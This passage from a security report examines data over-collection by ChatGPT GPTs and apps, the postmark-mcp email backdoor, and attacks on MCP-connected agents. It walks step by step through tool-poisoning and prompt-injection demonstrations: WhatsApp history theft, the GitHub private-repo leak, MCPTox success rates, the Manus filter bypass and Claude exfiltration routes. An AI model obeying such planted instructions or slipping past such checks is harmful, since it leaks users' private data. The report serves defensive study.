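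Some of the excess looks accidental. Nearly 2% of GPTs with Actions included OpenAI Profile, an example Action that OpenAI had offered to developers. It connected to OpenAI's models, which these GPTs could already use. The researchers suspect that many developers added it by mistake.

### What the privacy policies disclosed

OpenAI required a privacy policy for each Action but not for the GPT as a whole. ChatGPT did not show users which Actions a GPT contained, so they had little chance of finding the relevant policies. The researchers could retrieve policies for 94% of Actions, but many were useless. Among Actions whose policy text appeared at least four times in the collection, 27% had an empty policy and a third had another service's policy, such as GitHub's or Google's.

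A language model then compared each policy with the data that the Action collected and labelled each disclosure as clear, vague, missing, contradictory or false. Most data types had no matching disclosure. Nearly half of the Actions had policies that covered more than half of the data they collected, but only 5.8% had policies that covered all of it. The paper's abstract describes this 5.8% as clear disclosure, but the detailed results also count vague disclosures. One Action in the 5.8% had 20 vague disclosures and no clear ones.

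The true share of fully disclosed Actions may be somewhat higher than 5.8%. In a manual check of 113 Actions, about 13% of the gaps the model flagged were not real. For instance, it did not match "gender" with a policy that used the word "sex". One such error is enough to keep an Action from counting as fully disclosed, but the errors are too few to explain why most disclosures were missing. The study measured what the Actions requested, not what their operators stored or sold.

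### Current rules for ChatGPT apps

ChatGPT's catalogue of apps, the successors to custom GPTs, grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026, according to *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026). OpenAI reviews each app before publication, whereas in 2024 it said it might not review GPTs at all.

The written rules have also become more specific. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to everything in the ChatGPT directory and include these limits:

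- **Inputs:** A tool may request only the minimum it needs. Developers must not request the full conversation or add broad fields "just in case".
- **Location:** Developers must not request precise locations and should avoid fields for a city or coordinates. If a tool needs the user's location, it should get it through ChatGPT's own controls.
- **Restricted data:** Plugins may not collect payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers, passwords or API keys.
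- **Other sensitive data:** Collection must be strictly necessary, and the user must have consented after a prominent notice.
- **Privacy policy:** It must state what personal data the plugin collects, why, who receives it and how long they keep it.
- **Advertising:** Plugins may not serve advertisements. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had recently lifted its restrictions on advertising in GPTs.

The eight-parameter restaurant search would break several of these rules. Even the two-parameter version goes against the advice on city fields, although a user who searches for restaurants in Leeds may not live there.

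Users also get more warning now. VentureBeat reports that before a user connects an app, ChatGPT shows which types of data may be shared and links to the app's privacy policy. These notices can overstate or understate what an app receives. In *Data sharing consent dialog misrepresents form field schema as actual user PII*, a poster on OpenAI's developer forum complains that ChatGPT warned users that the form-building app Formesign would receive their social security and bank details, when the app received only the names of blank form fields.

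It is unclear how well OpenAI enforces the rules. It already banned password collection in 2024, when Wu and colleagues found Actions that collected passwords anyway, and there seems to be no comparable public count for the current directory. Once data reaches an app's server, the developer is responsible for it, and reviewers can't observe what happens there.

The directory's rules also do not cover MCP servers that people find elsewhere. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (*Ads for Agents*, 2026) examined 101,363 servers that accepted connections without a login in November 2026. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%, and received advertisements from 226 in their tests. The advertisements often depended on what the user asked. When they changed the topic of a query, 29% of the tools they tested replaced almost all of their advertisements, though 45% showed no change.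 Only 9.3% of the advertisements had an explicit label.

This shows that a search query can earn money for a tool's operator as well as produce an answer for the user. It does not show that advertising has declined since AdIntelli appeared in 3.5% of GPTs with Actions, because the earlier study counted GPTs and the later one counted servers. The later study also could not examine nearly 160,000 servers that required a login.

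A tool's parameter list shows what data it receives, but finding out where that data goes next requires examining the tool's code or network traffic. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) looked for privacy leaks in MCP servers from several catalogues and flagged 260 of the 2,153 servers in the developer-tools category of one catalogue, MCP Market. These are potential leaks and do not prove that anyone misused data.

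### postmark-mcp: one added line

In September 2025, a plugin for sending email began copying every message to its author. The plugin, postmark-mcp, was a local MCP server that people installed from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark, an email delivery service, had published a legitimate MCP server on GitHub. According to Koi, the security company that found the problem, the plugin's author had copied Postmark's code and published it on npm under the same name.

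Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp worked normally. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. That version added one line of code that sent the package's author a blind copy (BCC) of each outgoing email, hidden from the other recipients. The copied emails could include password-reset links, invoices and internal documents.

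The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* says that the line told agents to add the hidden recipient. Koi's account points to a simpler mechanism, in which the package's own code added the address after the model made a normal request. A user who checked the call before approving it would have seen the correct recipient, subject and text. A better-trained model would not have helped either, because the model never received the extra address. Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have kept the new line out.

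Koi's estimate of the damage rests on several guesses, which it openly calls a "guestimate". The table separates these from the reported download counts.

| Figure | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 downloads a week | Koi | Reported count |
| 1,643 downloads before removal | ThaiCERT and the email security company Paubox | Reported count |
| 300 organisations affected | Koi | Assumes that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation |
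| 10 to 50 emails a day from each | Koi | Assumption |
| 3,000 to 15,000 emails copied a day | Koi | The previous two figures multiplied |

The two download counts are hard to reconcile. If the total was about 1,643, the package could not have had 1,500 downloads a week for much more than one week. Some downloads may have been of the earlier, harmless versions, and one organisation can download a package many times. The number of people affected is therefore unknown, and Koi gives no count of emails copied. Koi sells a product for blocking such packages, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

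Postmark's statement supports the main facts. The company said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm. It said someone had impersonated the company, built trust over 15 versions and then added the backdoor in version 1.0.16. Koi says the author did not answer its questions but deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations but left existing copies running, so Koi advised users to uninstall the package and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

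### Why the user cannot tell the difference

Healthy Chef gave users recipes and postmark-mcp sent their emails, but both also passed data to someone who did not need it for the task. The cases differ legally. An operator that collects too much data may still act lawfully if it discloses this and users consent, although data-protection law in some countries also limits collection to what is necessary. The developer of postmark-mcp copied users' emails without disclosing it or asking for consent.

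The two problems also need different checks. Anyone who can read a tool's parameter list can spot excessive requests, so Wu and colleagues could study thousands of Actions without running them. Postmark-mcp's parameters would have looked reasonable, since an email tool needs the recipient and the full text. For the same reason, software that removes unnecessary values from calls would have let the message through. Koi found the copying by examining a change in the package's code. Outsiders can inspect a local server's code this way, but not a remote server's.

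## Hostile tool descriptions: the WhatsApp demonstration and MCPTox

Tool poisoning puts the attack in a tool's description. As with AMZPRO's description in ChatGPT, this text enters the model's context as soon as the user connects the server. The tool's code can be harmless and may never run, whereas the postmark-mcp package did its damage through code that never entered the model's context.

Suppose the operator of the weather server adds a line about how to address emails to its tool's description. The user never asks about the weather, so the agent never calls the weather tool. But when the user asks the agent to send an email, the model has both that line and the mail tool's description in its context, and it may follow both.

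### From a calculator to WhatsApp

Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for agents, named the attack in April 2025 in its post *MCP Security Notification*. The post describes two tests with the code editor Cursor and a tool for adding two numbers. In the first, the tool also had a parameter for a text note, and its description contained instructions to fill the note with two private files: Cursor's list of MCP servers, which typically holds credentials for them, and a key for logging in to other computers. Cursor did so, and its confirmation dialog did not show the key. Willison gives a version in which the tool's code sends the note to an outside address and then returns the correct sum.

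In the second test, Invariant connected a trusted server that provided an email tool. The calculator's description now claimed that every email had to go to one particular address for technical reasons. Cursor sent the user's emails to that address even when the user had named a different recipient.

The post also warned that an operator could change a description after the user had approved it. This makes three variants:

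| Variant | What the attacker does | Does the agent have to call the hostile tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | Adds instructions that take effect when the agent uses the hostile tool | Usually |
| Interference with another tool ("shadowing") | Adds instructions that change how the agent uses a trusted server's tool | No |
| Change after approval ("rug pull") | Gets approval for a harmless description, then replaces it with a hostile one | Depends on the new text |

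Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, combined interference with a change after approval. The user's agent, running in a host such as Cursor or Claude Desktop, already had a legitimate WhatsApp server that could list chats and send messages. The attack then went as follows:

1. The user added a second server with a single tool, which returned a fact of the day. The description was harmless, and the user approved it.
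2. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description. The host did not notify the user.
3. The new text claimed that WhatsApp messages had to go through a relay number, which belonged to the attacker, and had to include the results of any earlier chat listing.
4. The user asked the agent to send a message. The model called the legitimate WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number and added the chat history after a long run of spaces.
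5. The host asked for confirmation. Its dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi", while the history was out of sight to the right.
6. Once the user approved, WhatsApp delivered the history to the attacker.

The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, so a sandbox around that server would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the message was addressed to the attacker. Invariant claims that the attack can take a user's entire chat history, but only if the history is already in the agent's context. The post doesn't give the number of attempts, and it advertises the company's own security products. Later that month, another security company, Trail of Bits, described a similar attack in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025). In that attack, a hostile description makes the model forward the whole conversation when the user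 types a common phrase such as "thank you".

Two days after the first WhatsApp test, Invariant Labs added one that needed no hostile server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing the instructions, and the agent read it while listing chats and leaked the user's contacts. This attack took more work than the first because the message had to imitate the end of a record in the chat list. Invariant suspected that tool results influence models less than tool descriptions do. Its later GitHub demonstration also relied on text in a trusted server's data.

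### How MCPTox measured the attack

These demonstrations showed that tool poisoning could work, but not how often. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each test case paired an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool, which the researchers listed in the model's context alongside the server's real tools. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 helped draft the cases. The researchers then checked by hand that one of the real tools could carry out the harmful action, so that the agent never had to call the poisoned one.

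The cases followed three templates:

| Template | Example | Cases | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for the poisoned tool triggers a different action | The user asks for the time, and the agent reads a private key | 224 | 36.7% |
| A request for another tool triggers an extra action | The user asks for a new file, and the agent first reads a private key as a "security check" | 548 | 26.7% |
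| A request for another tool goes ahead with a changed parameter | The user sends an email, and the agent changes the recipient | 725 | 46.7% |

These counts add up to 1,497, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 1,348. The WhatsApp attack fits the third template, which was the most successful. The agent still does roughly what the user asked, so the model has fewer signs of an attack to detect.

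According to Wang and colleagues, an effective poisoned description needs a trigger, a harmful action and a plausible reason for that action. They also took instructions from InjecAgent, an older test set for injections in tool results, and placed them in tool descriptions. These instructions had no trigger and succeeded at most 0.1% of the time against a small Qwen3 model, compared with 41.8% for the MCPTox cases. The researchers suggest that a tool result stands out because it is the latest item in the context, whereas a description is one of many. Invariant had guessed the opposite. Neither group tested equally well-adapted text in both positions, so the question remains open.

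MCPTox tested 20 model settings, counting some models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. Explicit refusals were rare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the hostile text. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox counts this as a failed attack because it is less stealthy, but the call would still have sent a request to the attacker's server.

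Small changes in the wording of hostile text could greatly affect an attack's success rate. Marking the text as important cut the success rate of changed-parameter attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 47.7% to 6.4%, while prefacing it with an order to ignore earlier instructions raised the rate to 53.7%. On average across all models, both additions helped the attacker slightly. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle an attacker who keeps rewriting the text.

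### Whether more capable models are more susceptible

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often easier to attack because they followed instructions better. Their main evidence comes from Qwen3, which they tested in four sizes.

| Size of Qwen3 (billions of weights) | Success rate without reasoning | Success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 | 5.1% | 27.1% |
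| 32 | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate at every model size, by 22 to 35 percentage points. The effect of size is less clear, since the 14-billion-parameter model was the most resistant and the largest was more resistant than the 32-billion-parameter model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an attack success rate of 34.3%, was also less susceptible than several smaller models.

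Newer models do not fit the pattern well. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), who work for the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, tested 18 models in 45 attack scenarios. They ran each combination in 11 software libraries for building agents and once more through OpenAI's interface with no library. MCPTox had recorded only which calls a model requested, but in this study the tools ran, and a separate server recorded any stolen secrets that reached it.

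Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs overall, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Only 8 of 530 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description, whereas refusals were rare in MCPTox. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway, so recognising an attack does not guarantee that a model will resist it.

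The overall rate also depends on a broad definition of success. In 64.9% of the 2,113 successful attacks, the evidence was the agent's call to the attacker's tool. In another 23.0%, the agent had also contacted the attacker's server. The researchers confirmed the theft of a secret in the remaining 12.1%, or just under 3% of all valid runs.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports more mixed results for tools that web pages offer to agents. In one test of misleading descriptions, Claude Opus 4.6 called the malicious tool 38% of the time, compared with 75% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.4 called it 78% of the time, up from 72% for GPT-4o. Attacks that exploited weaknesses in the protocol instead of using persuasive wording still succeeded at least 94% of the time on average against the newer models.

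These studies don't show how much resistance has improved, because they used different attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli also built most of their scenarios from published techniques, which developers may have trained their newer models to recognise. But their results rule out the simple view that greater capability makes a model easier to poison.

### When the description and the code disagree

Deliberately hostile descriptions seem to be uncommon in public registries, though estimates vary. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found suspicious tool metadata on only 18 servers across four registries. Five of those appeared to be innocent, such as one with an email tool whose description directed the model to use a second tool to clear handled messages from the inbox. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*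 (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) cites an earlier study that found signs of tool poisoning on 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers.

Inaccurate descriptions are much more common. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They counted a tool as inconsistent if its code did something different from what its description claimed, or had effects the description left out. A language model compared each description with the code twice, once for agreement and once for disagreement, and a third query settled any conflict. In a test on 400 real tools, the method found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of those it reported were genuine.

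The researchers found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of the total, and 35% of servers had at least one. A further 2,170 tools had no description at all. The mismatches included these:

| What the description claimed | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Converts a local PDF file | Uploaded the file to an outside service |
| Asks the user to approve an order to a trading exchange | Submitted the order without asking |
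| Repeats a message | Added a secret key to the reply |
| Gives a local weather forecast | Looked up exchange rates |

Most of these mismatches are probably mistakes. The most common type, at 35.4%, was a description that promised more than the code could do, and Shi and colleagues note that descriptions often fall out of date as developers change the code. But the agent cannot tell an honest mistake from an attack. Postmark-mcp belongs in the same category, since no description mentioned its hidden copies.

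Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had earlier reached a similar figure with a different method. In *Don’t believe everything you read*, they compared the code of 10,240 servers with their documentation and found substantial mismatches on about 13%. They looked for undocumented functions and ignored exaggerated claims. For example, the documentation for longport-mcp, a server for a share-trading service, did not mention that the server could place and cancel orders. The researchers used each server's general documentation, so some of these functions may have appeared in the tool list that the model received.

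Even an accurate description can omit some of what a tool can access. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *My Credentials, Please* that 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) could access files although their stated purpose did not involve them. Many had a good reason, such as saving their own data, so the researchers treated this access only as a sign that a server needed closer inspection. They then ran selected tools and confirmed 150 cases in which a tool could reveal a file outside its proper scope. For example, one tool in Anthropic's own Git server could add a file from outside the project to the next set of changes, and a second tool would then display the file's contents. An attacker could exploit this by influencing the file name that the agent passed to the first tool, without altering any description.

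### What the proposed defences stop

Users and hosts have four main defences against hostile descriptions. The table shows how each one applies to the three variants.

| Defence | Direct poisoning | Interference with another tool | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the full description | Stops it if the user reads the text and sees the danger | Same | Misses it unless the host also shows the new text |
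| Ask again when the description changes | Misses a description that was hostile from the start | Same | Stops it if the user rejects the new text |
| Scan descriptions for instructions | Catches some cases | Catches some cases | Catches some cases if the host repeats the scan after each change |
| Treat the server as untrusted | Stops it if the host blocks the server or keeps it away from private data | Stops it if the host blocks the server or keeps its descriptions away from other tools | Misses it if the server has already gained trust |

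Showing the tool description is the defence that depends most on the user. Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven hosts and found that five did not automatically check what servers sent. Cline and Claude's command-line program showed tool descriptions during setup. When the agent later requested a call, Cline and Claude Desktop displayed all the parameters, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. The WhatsApp demonstration had exploited this need to scroll. Even the full text can be hard to judge, because a harmless tool may also give instructions about another tool, as the email tool mentioned above did.

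The same researchers argue that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't show this because they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every host except one. Shaikh and Montaruli varied both the host and the model. Nine of their agent-building libraries had success rates between 23% and 26%, while rates differed much more between models. But these libraries lack the approval dialogs of a finished application, so the comparison may not hold for ordinary users.

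None of the libraries had a defence designed for tool poisoning, but two did better because of other features. Pydantic AI rejected tools with duplicate names, which blocked some attacks and lowered its rate to 16.6%. AG2's limits on how tools could run lowered its rate to 4.6%. The researchers filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected them all.

A host can pin each approved description and ask for approval again if it changes, as Invariant Labs recommended in its first post. This would have interrupted the WhatsApp attack at the second step. But the pin must also cover the server's code, because an operator can change what a tool does without changing its description, as in the postmark-mcp case and the later Plugin4Shell attack.

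Outside reviews can go out of date in the same way. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Registry Description Drift*, summarises a study by Gautam Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days. Of the review verdicts that no longer matched a server's registry entry, 51% were out of date from the start because the text had changed before the reviewer assessed it. The study tracked only these entries, which are short catalogue summaries, and not the tool descriptions that enter the model's context. Still, a verdict is of little use unless it identifies the exact text the reviewer read.

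Scanning has so far been unreliable. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that searched descriptions for suspicious patterns. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners that examine whole servers rated 96.89% of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners' results often conflicted.

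Huang, Huang and colleagues point out that the specification does not require hosts to validate the descriptions they receive, even those from untrusted servers. Labeling a server as untrusted stops none of the three variants if the host still loads its descriptions into the shared context.

MCP also lets developers add optional safety annotations to a tool. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tested 400 randomly chosen servers, fewer than half of which completed the initial connection, and found that 58.8% of tools lacked annotations. The server's author writes the annotations, so a hostile author can mark a dangerous tool as safe.

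## Too much access: the GitHub MCP server and private repositories

A plugin that works as described can still leak private data if it has more access than the task needs. One example is GitHub's official MCP server, which uses the access the user has given it. In May 2025 Invariant Labs got an agent to publish private data through this server just by writing a bug report, without altering the server or its tool descriptions.

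### The demonstration

On GitHub, a *repository* holds a project's files and their history. Anyone can read a public repository and open an *issue* (a bug report or suggestion) there. Only the owner and people with permission can read a private repository. A *pull request* proposes a change to a repository's files, and anyone can see it if the repository is public. Software that acts for a user sends GitHub a *token*, a secret string that identifies the user's account and determines what the software is allowed to do.

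Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public Pac-Man game and several private repositories. The attack ran in this order:

1. The researchers, playing the attacker, opened an issue in the public repository. It claimed that the game's author deserved more recognition and asked for a profile of the author and a list of their other projects.
2. Playing the user, they asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the game's open issues.
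3. The GitHub server returned the issues, and the hostile text entered the model's context.
4. The model requested files from the private repositories. The user's token covered them, so GitHub supplied the contents.
5. The model wrote what it had found into the game's public description file and submitted the change as a pull request.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

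The post documents one successful run with one model and gives no success rate. It still claims that the problem affects every agent that uses the server, whatever the model. Any model with the same token and tools could make the same calls, but the post gives no evidence of how often other models would.

Newer models may be harder to trick. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret file by emailing it. The agent received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the secret. But the test was easier for the agent than normal use would be. The agent's instructions named the secret file, while the GitHub user had given Claude no such warning about the private repositories. The instructions also told the agent not to reply to emails, so most attackers probably got no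 feedback. After about 500 emails, the agent wrote that it was probably taking part in a security exercise.

Attacks through GitHub text continued after this demonstration. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid bounties for similar flaws in their agents but published no advisories. Users of older versions may therefore not know they are exposed.

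### Why GitHub's access checks did not help

Like the WebPilot and Zapier attack of 2023, this was a confused-deputy attack, but it needed only one plugin. The attacker could write a public issue but not read the private repositories. The agent could do both because it held the user's token, and the text of the issue got it to use that token for the attacker.

GitHub checked the token on each call, and the token did allow the call. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also stresses that the attack used no bug in the server, which works with the rights of the user's account. This kind of access check establishes whose credentials a program holds. Stopping a confused deputy would also require knowing who wanted the action, which the call doesn't specify. The model can't reliably supply that information either, because it reads the user's request and the stranger's issue as one text.

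For this reason, Invariant argues that GitHub cannot fix the problem by patching its server. Checking tool descriptions would not help either, because the attack did not use tool poisoning and the descriptions were accurate.

### Three elements that together allow theft

The security writer Simon Willison set out a simple condition for this kind of theft. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can steal data when an agent combines:

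- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker can influence
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

Willison had expected the danger to come from users who combined several MCP servers. He writes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that Invariant's post showed him that GitHub's server supplied all three elements by itself. Removing any one of them would have stopped the theft, but the user would lose something different in each case.

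**Without private data.** The user gives the agent a token that covers only the game's repository. The model may still try to follow the instructions in the hostile issue, but GitHub refuses any request for a private file, so the pull request could contain only public information. The agent can no longer check whether a bug reported in the public game also affects a private version. The attacker can still trick the agent into proposing a bad change to the public game.

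**Without untrusted content.** The agent keeps its access to private repositories but reads only issues written by people the user trusts, so the hostile text never reaches the model. However, the user had asked for a review of the open issues, and most of the useful ones may come from strangers. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, calls untrusted content probably the easiest element for most people to limit. That may be true of web research, where a list of approved sites is often enough, but public issue trackers exist to collect text from strangers. Internal trackers can have the same problem. The guide describes an attack on Jira, a project-management program that some companies set up to receive support requests from the public automatically.

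Without an outward channel, the agent can read everything but cannot open pull requests, post comments or contact other websites. It may collect the user's salary and repository names, but it can show them only to the user. The user has to publish every reply and code change by hand, and the hostile issue could still distort the agent's answer.

Willison generally considers the outward channel the easiest of the three to remove without making an agent much less useful. In June 2026 OpenAI added this option to ChatGPT as Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomed the feature because fixed rules enforce it, so an attacker cannot use prompts to make the model ignore it. He also quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying the mode reduces functionality and is meant for people at elevated risk.

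It is hard to find every outward channel. Merely loading an image can leak data if the model puts the data in the image's web address. Willison's collection also includes two ways around Anthropic's restrictions:

- Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could contact only approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own service. Researchers at Prompt Armor had the agent upload the user's files there under the attacker's account.
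- Claude's tool for reading web pages could open only addresses that the user or a search had supplied, or that appeared on a page it had already read. Ayush Paul built a site with one link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

A user can also split a task into separate sessions so that none has all three elements. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends this, with a human check between sessions. For the GitHub task, one session could summarise the public issues without access to anything private. The user would read the summary, choose a bug and start a second session with the private code but without the original issues. The check is important because a summary can carry hostile instructions into the next session, as the attack on Auto-GPT showed. CaMeL, a research design covered later,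 enforces a similar separation with an interpreter.

### Manus and Gmail

A connected mailbox gives an agent access to both private data and untrusted content in one place. In October 2026, Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, reported a flaw in how the AI agent Manus handled Gmail. The account below comes from TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*.

The researchers first emailed hidden instructions to a mailbox that Manus could read. Manus warned the user about them, but the researchers concluded from its response that it had already begun to follow the instructions when a security check interrupted it. They then looked for a form of text that the check would not recognise in time. Standard encoding failed, but an obscure notation that writes JavaScript with very few different characters worked. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display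 it, and this ran the code on its server before Manus warned the user.

The code was a harmless test statement, and TechRadar's account does not describe any theft of emails. Salt Labs proved that a stranger's email could cause code to run in the environment where Manus worked. At least in 2025, that environment also had a way out. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* showed that injected instructions could open Manus's machine to the internet without the user's confirmation.

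Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the technique no longer works. The fix closed one way past the check, but Manus still has to read email from strangers to be useful as an email assistant. Salt Labs concludes that companies must also control what an agent does with its tools, and Salt Security sells products for that purpose.

### Limiting what the agent may do

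**Token scope** is the most direct control because GitHub enforces it regardless of what the model has read. In *GitHub MCP exploited*, a Hacker News discussion, a user called losvedir objected that the attack was unsurprising, because GitHub lets users create tokens for a single repository and anyone who gives an agent a broader token should expect it to use all of that access. The objection is sound for this demonstration. The user in this demonstration asked only about issues in the public game's repository, so a token for that repository would have been enough and would have prevented the leak.

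Invariant argues that token permissions are often too rigid for agents. Users have to choose a token before the work starts, but an agent may discover halfway through that it needs another repository. This gives anyone who wants to avoid interruptions a reason to grant broad access from the start.

MCP's authorisation rules apply when a host connects to a server. The stricter checks in the July 2026 revision help against stolen or misdirected credentials. In the GitHub attack, however, the user's own host presented the user's valid token, so the new checks would not have rejected it.

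**Read-only access** removes the tools that change or publish anything. *Agentic AI and Security* rates a read-only token as a much smaller risk than one with write access. With a read-only token, the agent could have read the private repositories but could not have created the pull request. The restriction applies to only one server, so if the same session includes an email or web plugin, the agent can read the data through GitHub and send it out through that plugin.

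Invariant recommends limiting an agent to **one repository per session**, and its own product, Guardrails, enforces this rule. The software compares the repository and owner named in each call and stops the agent when they change. Under this rule, an agent that had read the game's issues could not open a private repository in the same session, even though the token allowed it. It could still work on the private code in a different session.

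This rule is more flexible than a narrow token, but the comparison printed in Invariant's post might miss a call that lists all of a user's repositories, since such a call need not name any single one. That gap matters because the leaked data included the names of private projects. The rule would also block legitimate work, such as fixing a bug in a shared library and then updating the program that uses it.

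### Approval prompts and sandboxes

Approval prompts leave the user to decide whether each tool call runs. The GitHub attack needed several calls to private repositories and one to publish the result, so an attentive user had several chances to stop it. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* makes this point but adds that the researchers doubted users would check.

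Anthropic's data from Claude Code support that doubt. A 2026 Anthropic engineering post reports that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when a decision seems to deserve their attention.

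A controlled study gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention from clicking through many similar requests.

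Many users also avoid the prompts. In the same post, Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a classifier to review each call and block those it rates as risky. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. It also now checks whether a pull request would go to a public repository, as it did in the last step of the GitHub attack. In another test, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The test is weak evidence that the classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. The attacks had also been tuned on an older model and could not adapt to the new defence.

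These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, although an outside company ran the injection test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* describes a much less favourable test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Willison accepts that the classifier does better than tired users but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts the classifier could recognise a malicious software package if the project's instructions presented the package as a normal part of testing.

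A sandbox limits what the agent can reach instead of judging each action. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to restrict access to both files and network connections, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic introduced it in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and says it reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure does not show how many attacks the sandbox stopped, but fewer prompts may help people take the remaining ones seriously.

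A sandbox on the user's computer would not have stopped the GitHub attack by itself, because the private files were on GitHub's servers and the agent reached them through a permitted connection. *Agentic AI and Security* notes that putting a GitHub MCP server in a container does not stop it from delivering hostile issues to the model. Sandboxes are more useful when an agent has too much access to files on the user's own computer.

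### Tools that can reach files outside their purpose

A local MCP server runs with the user's own rights, so approving a call to one of its tools does not limit the server to the files that the tool is meant to use. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker influences the file name that an agent passes to such a tool.

The paper calls this problem *filesystem capability laundering*. It occurs when an attacker can steer a tool with a harmless declared purpose into reading or changing files that this purpose does not justify. The paper defines it with two sets. Reach(*t*) contains everything tool *t* can read or write when an attacker influences its parameters. B(*t*; *d*) contains what the tool should be able to read or write, given its description and the user's configuration *d*. Laundering is possible when Reach(*t*) includes anything outside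 B(*t*; *d*).

A tool in Anthropic's Git server illustrates the definition. It created new repositories without checking that the chosen folder was inside the user's workspace. An attacker could get it to turn the folder with the user's login keys into a repository. The server's other tools could then display the folder's contents while appearing to stay within their limits. Anthropic removed the tool in September 2025. The paper credits another researcher, Yarden Porat, with the first report.

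To look for such flaws, the researchers catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries. Many were remote, unavailable or impossible to start, so a language model classified the purpose and file access of only 4,806. These included the 787 servers mentioned earlier, whose file access did not match their stated purpose. Code analysis then produced results for 4,292 servers and flagged possible weaknesses in 2,818.

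A flag did not count as a confirmed flaw. For selected tools, the researchers used a language model and the source code to infer which files the tool needed. They placed a fake credential outside those limits and ran three tests:

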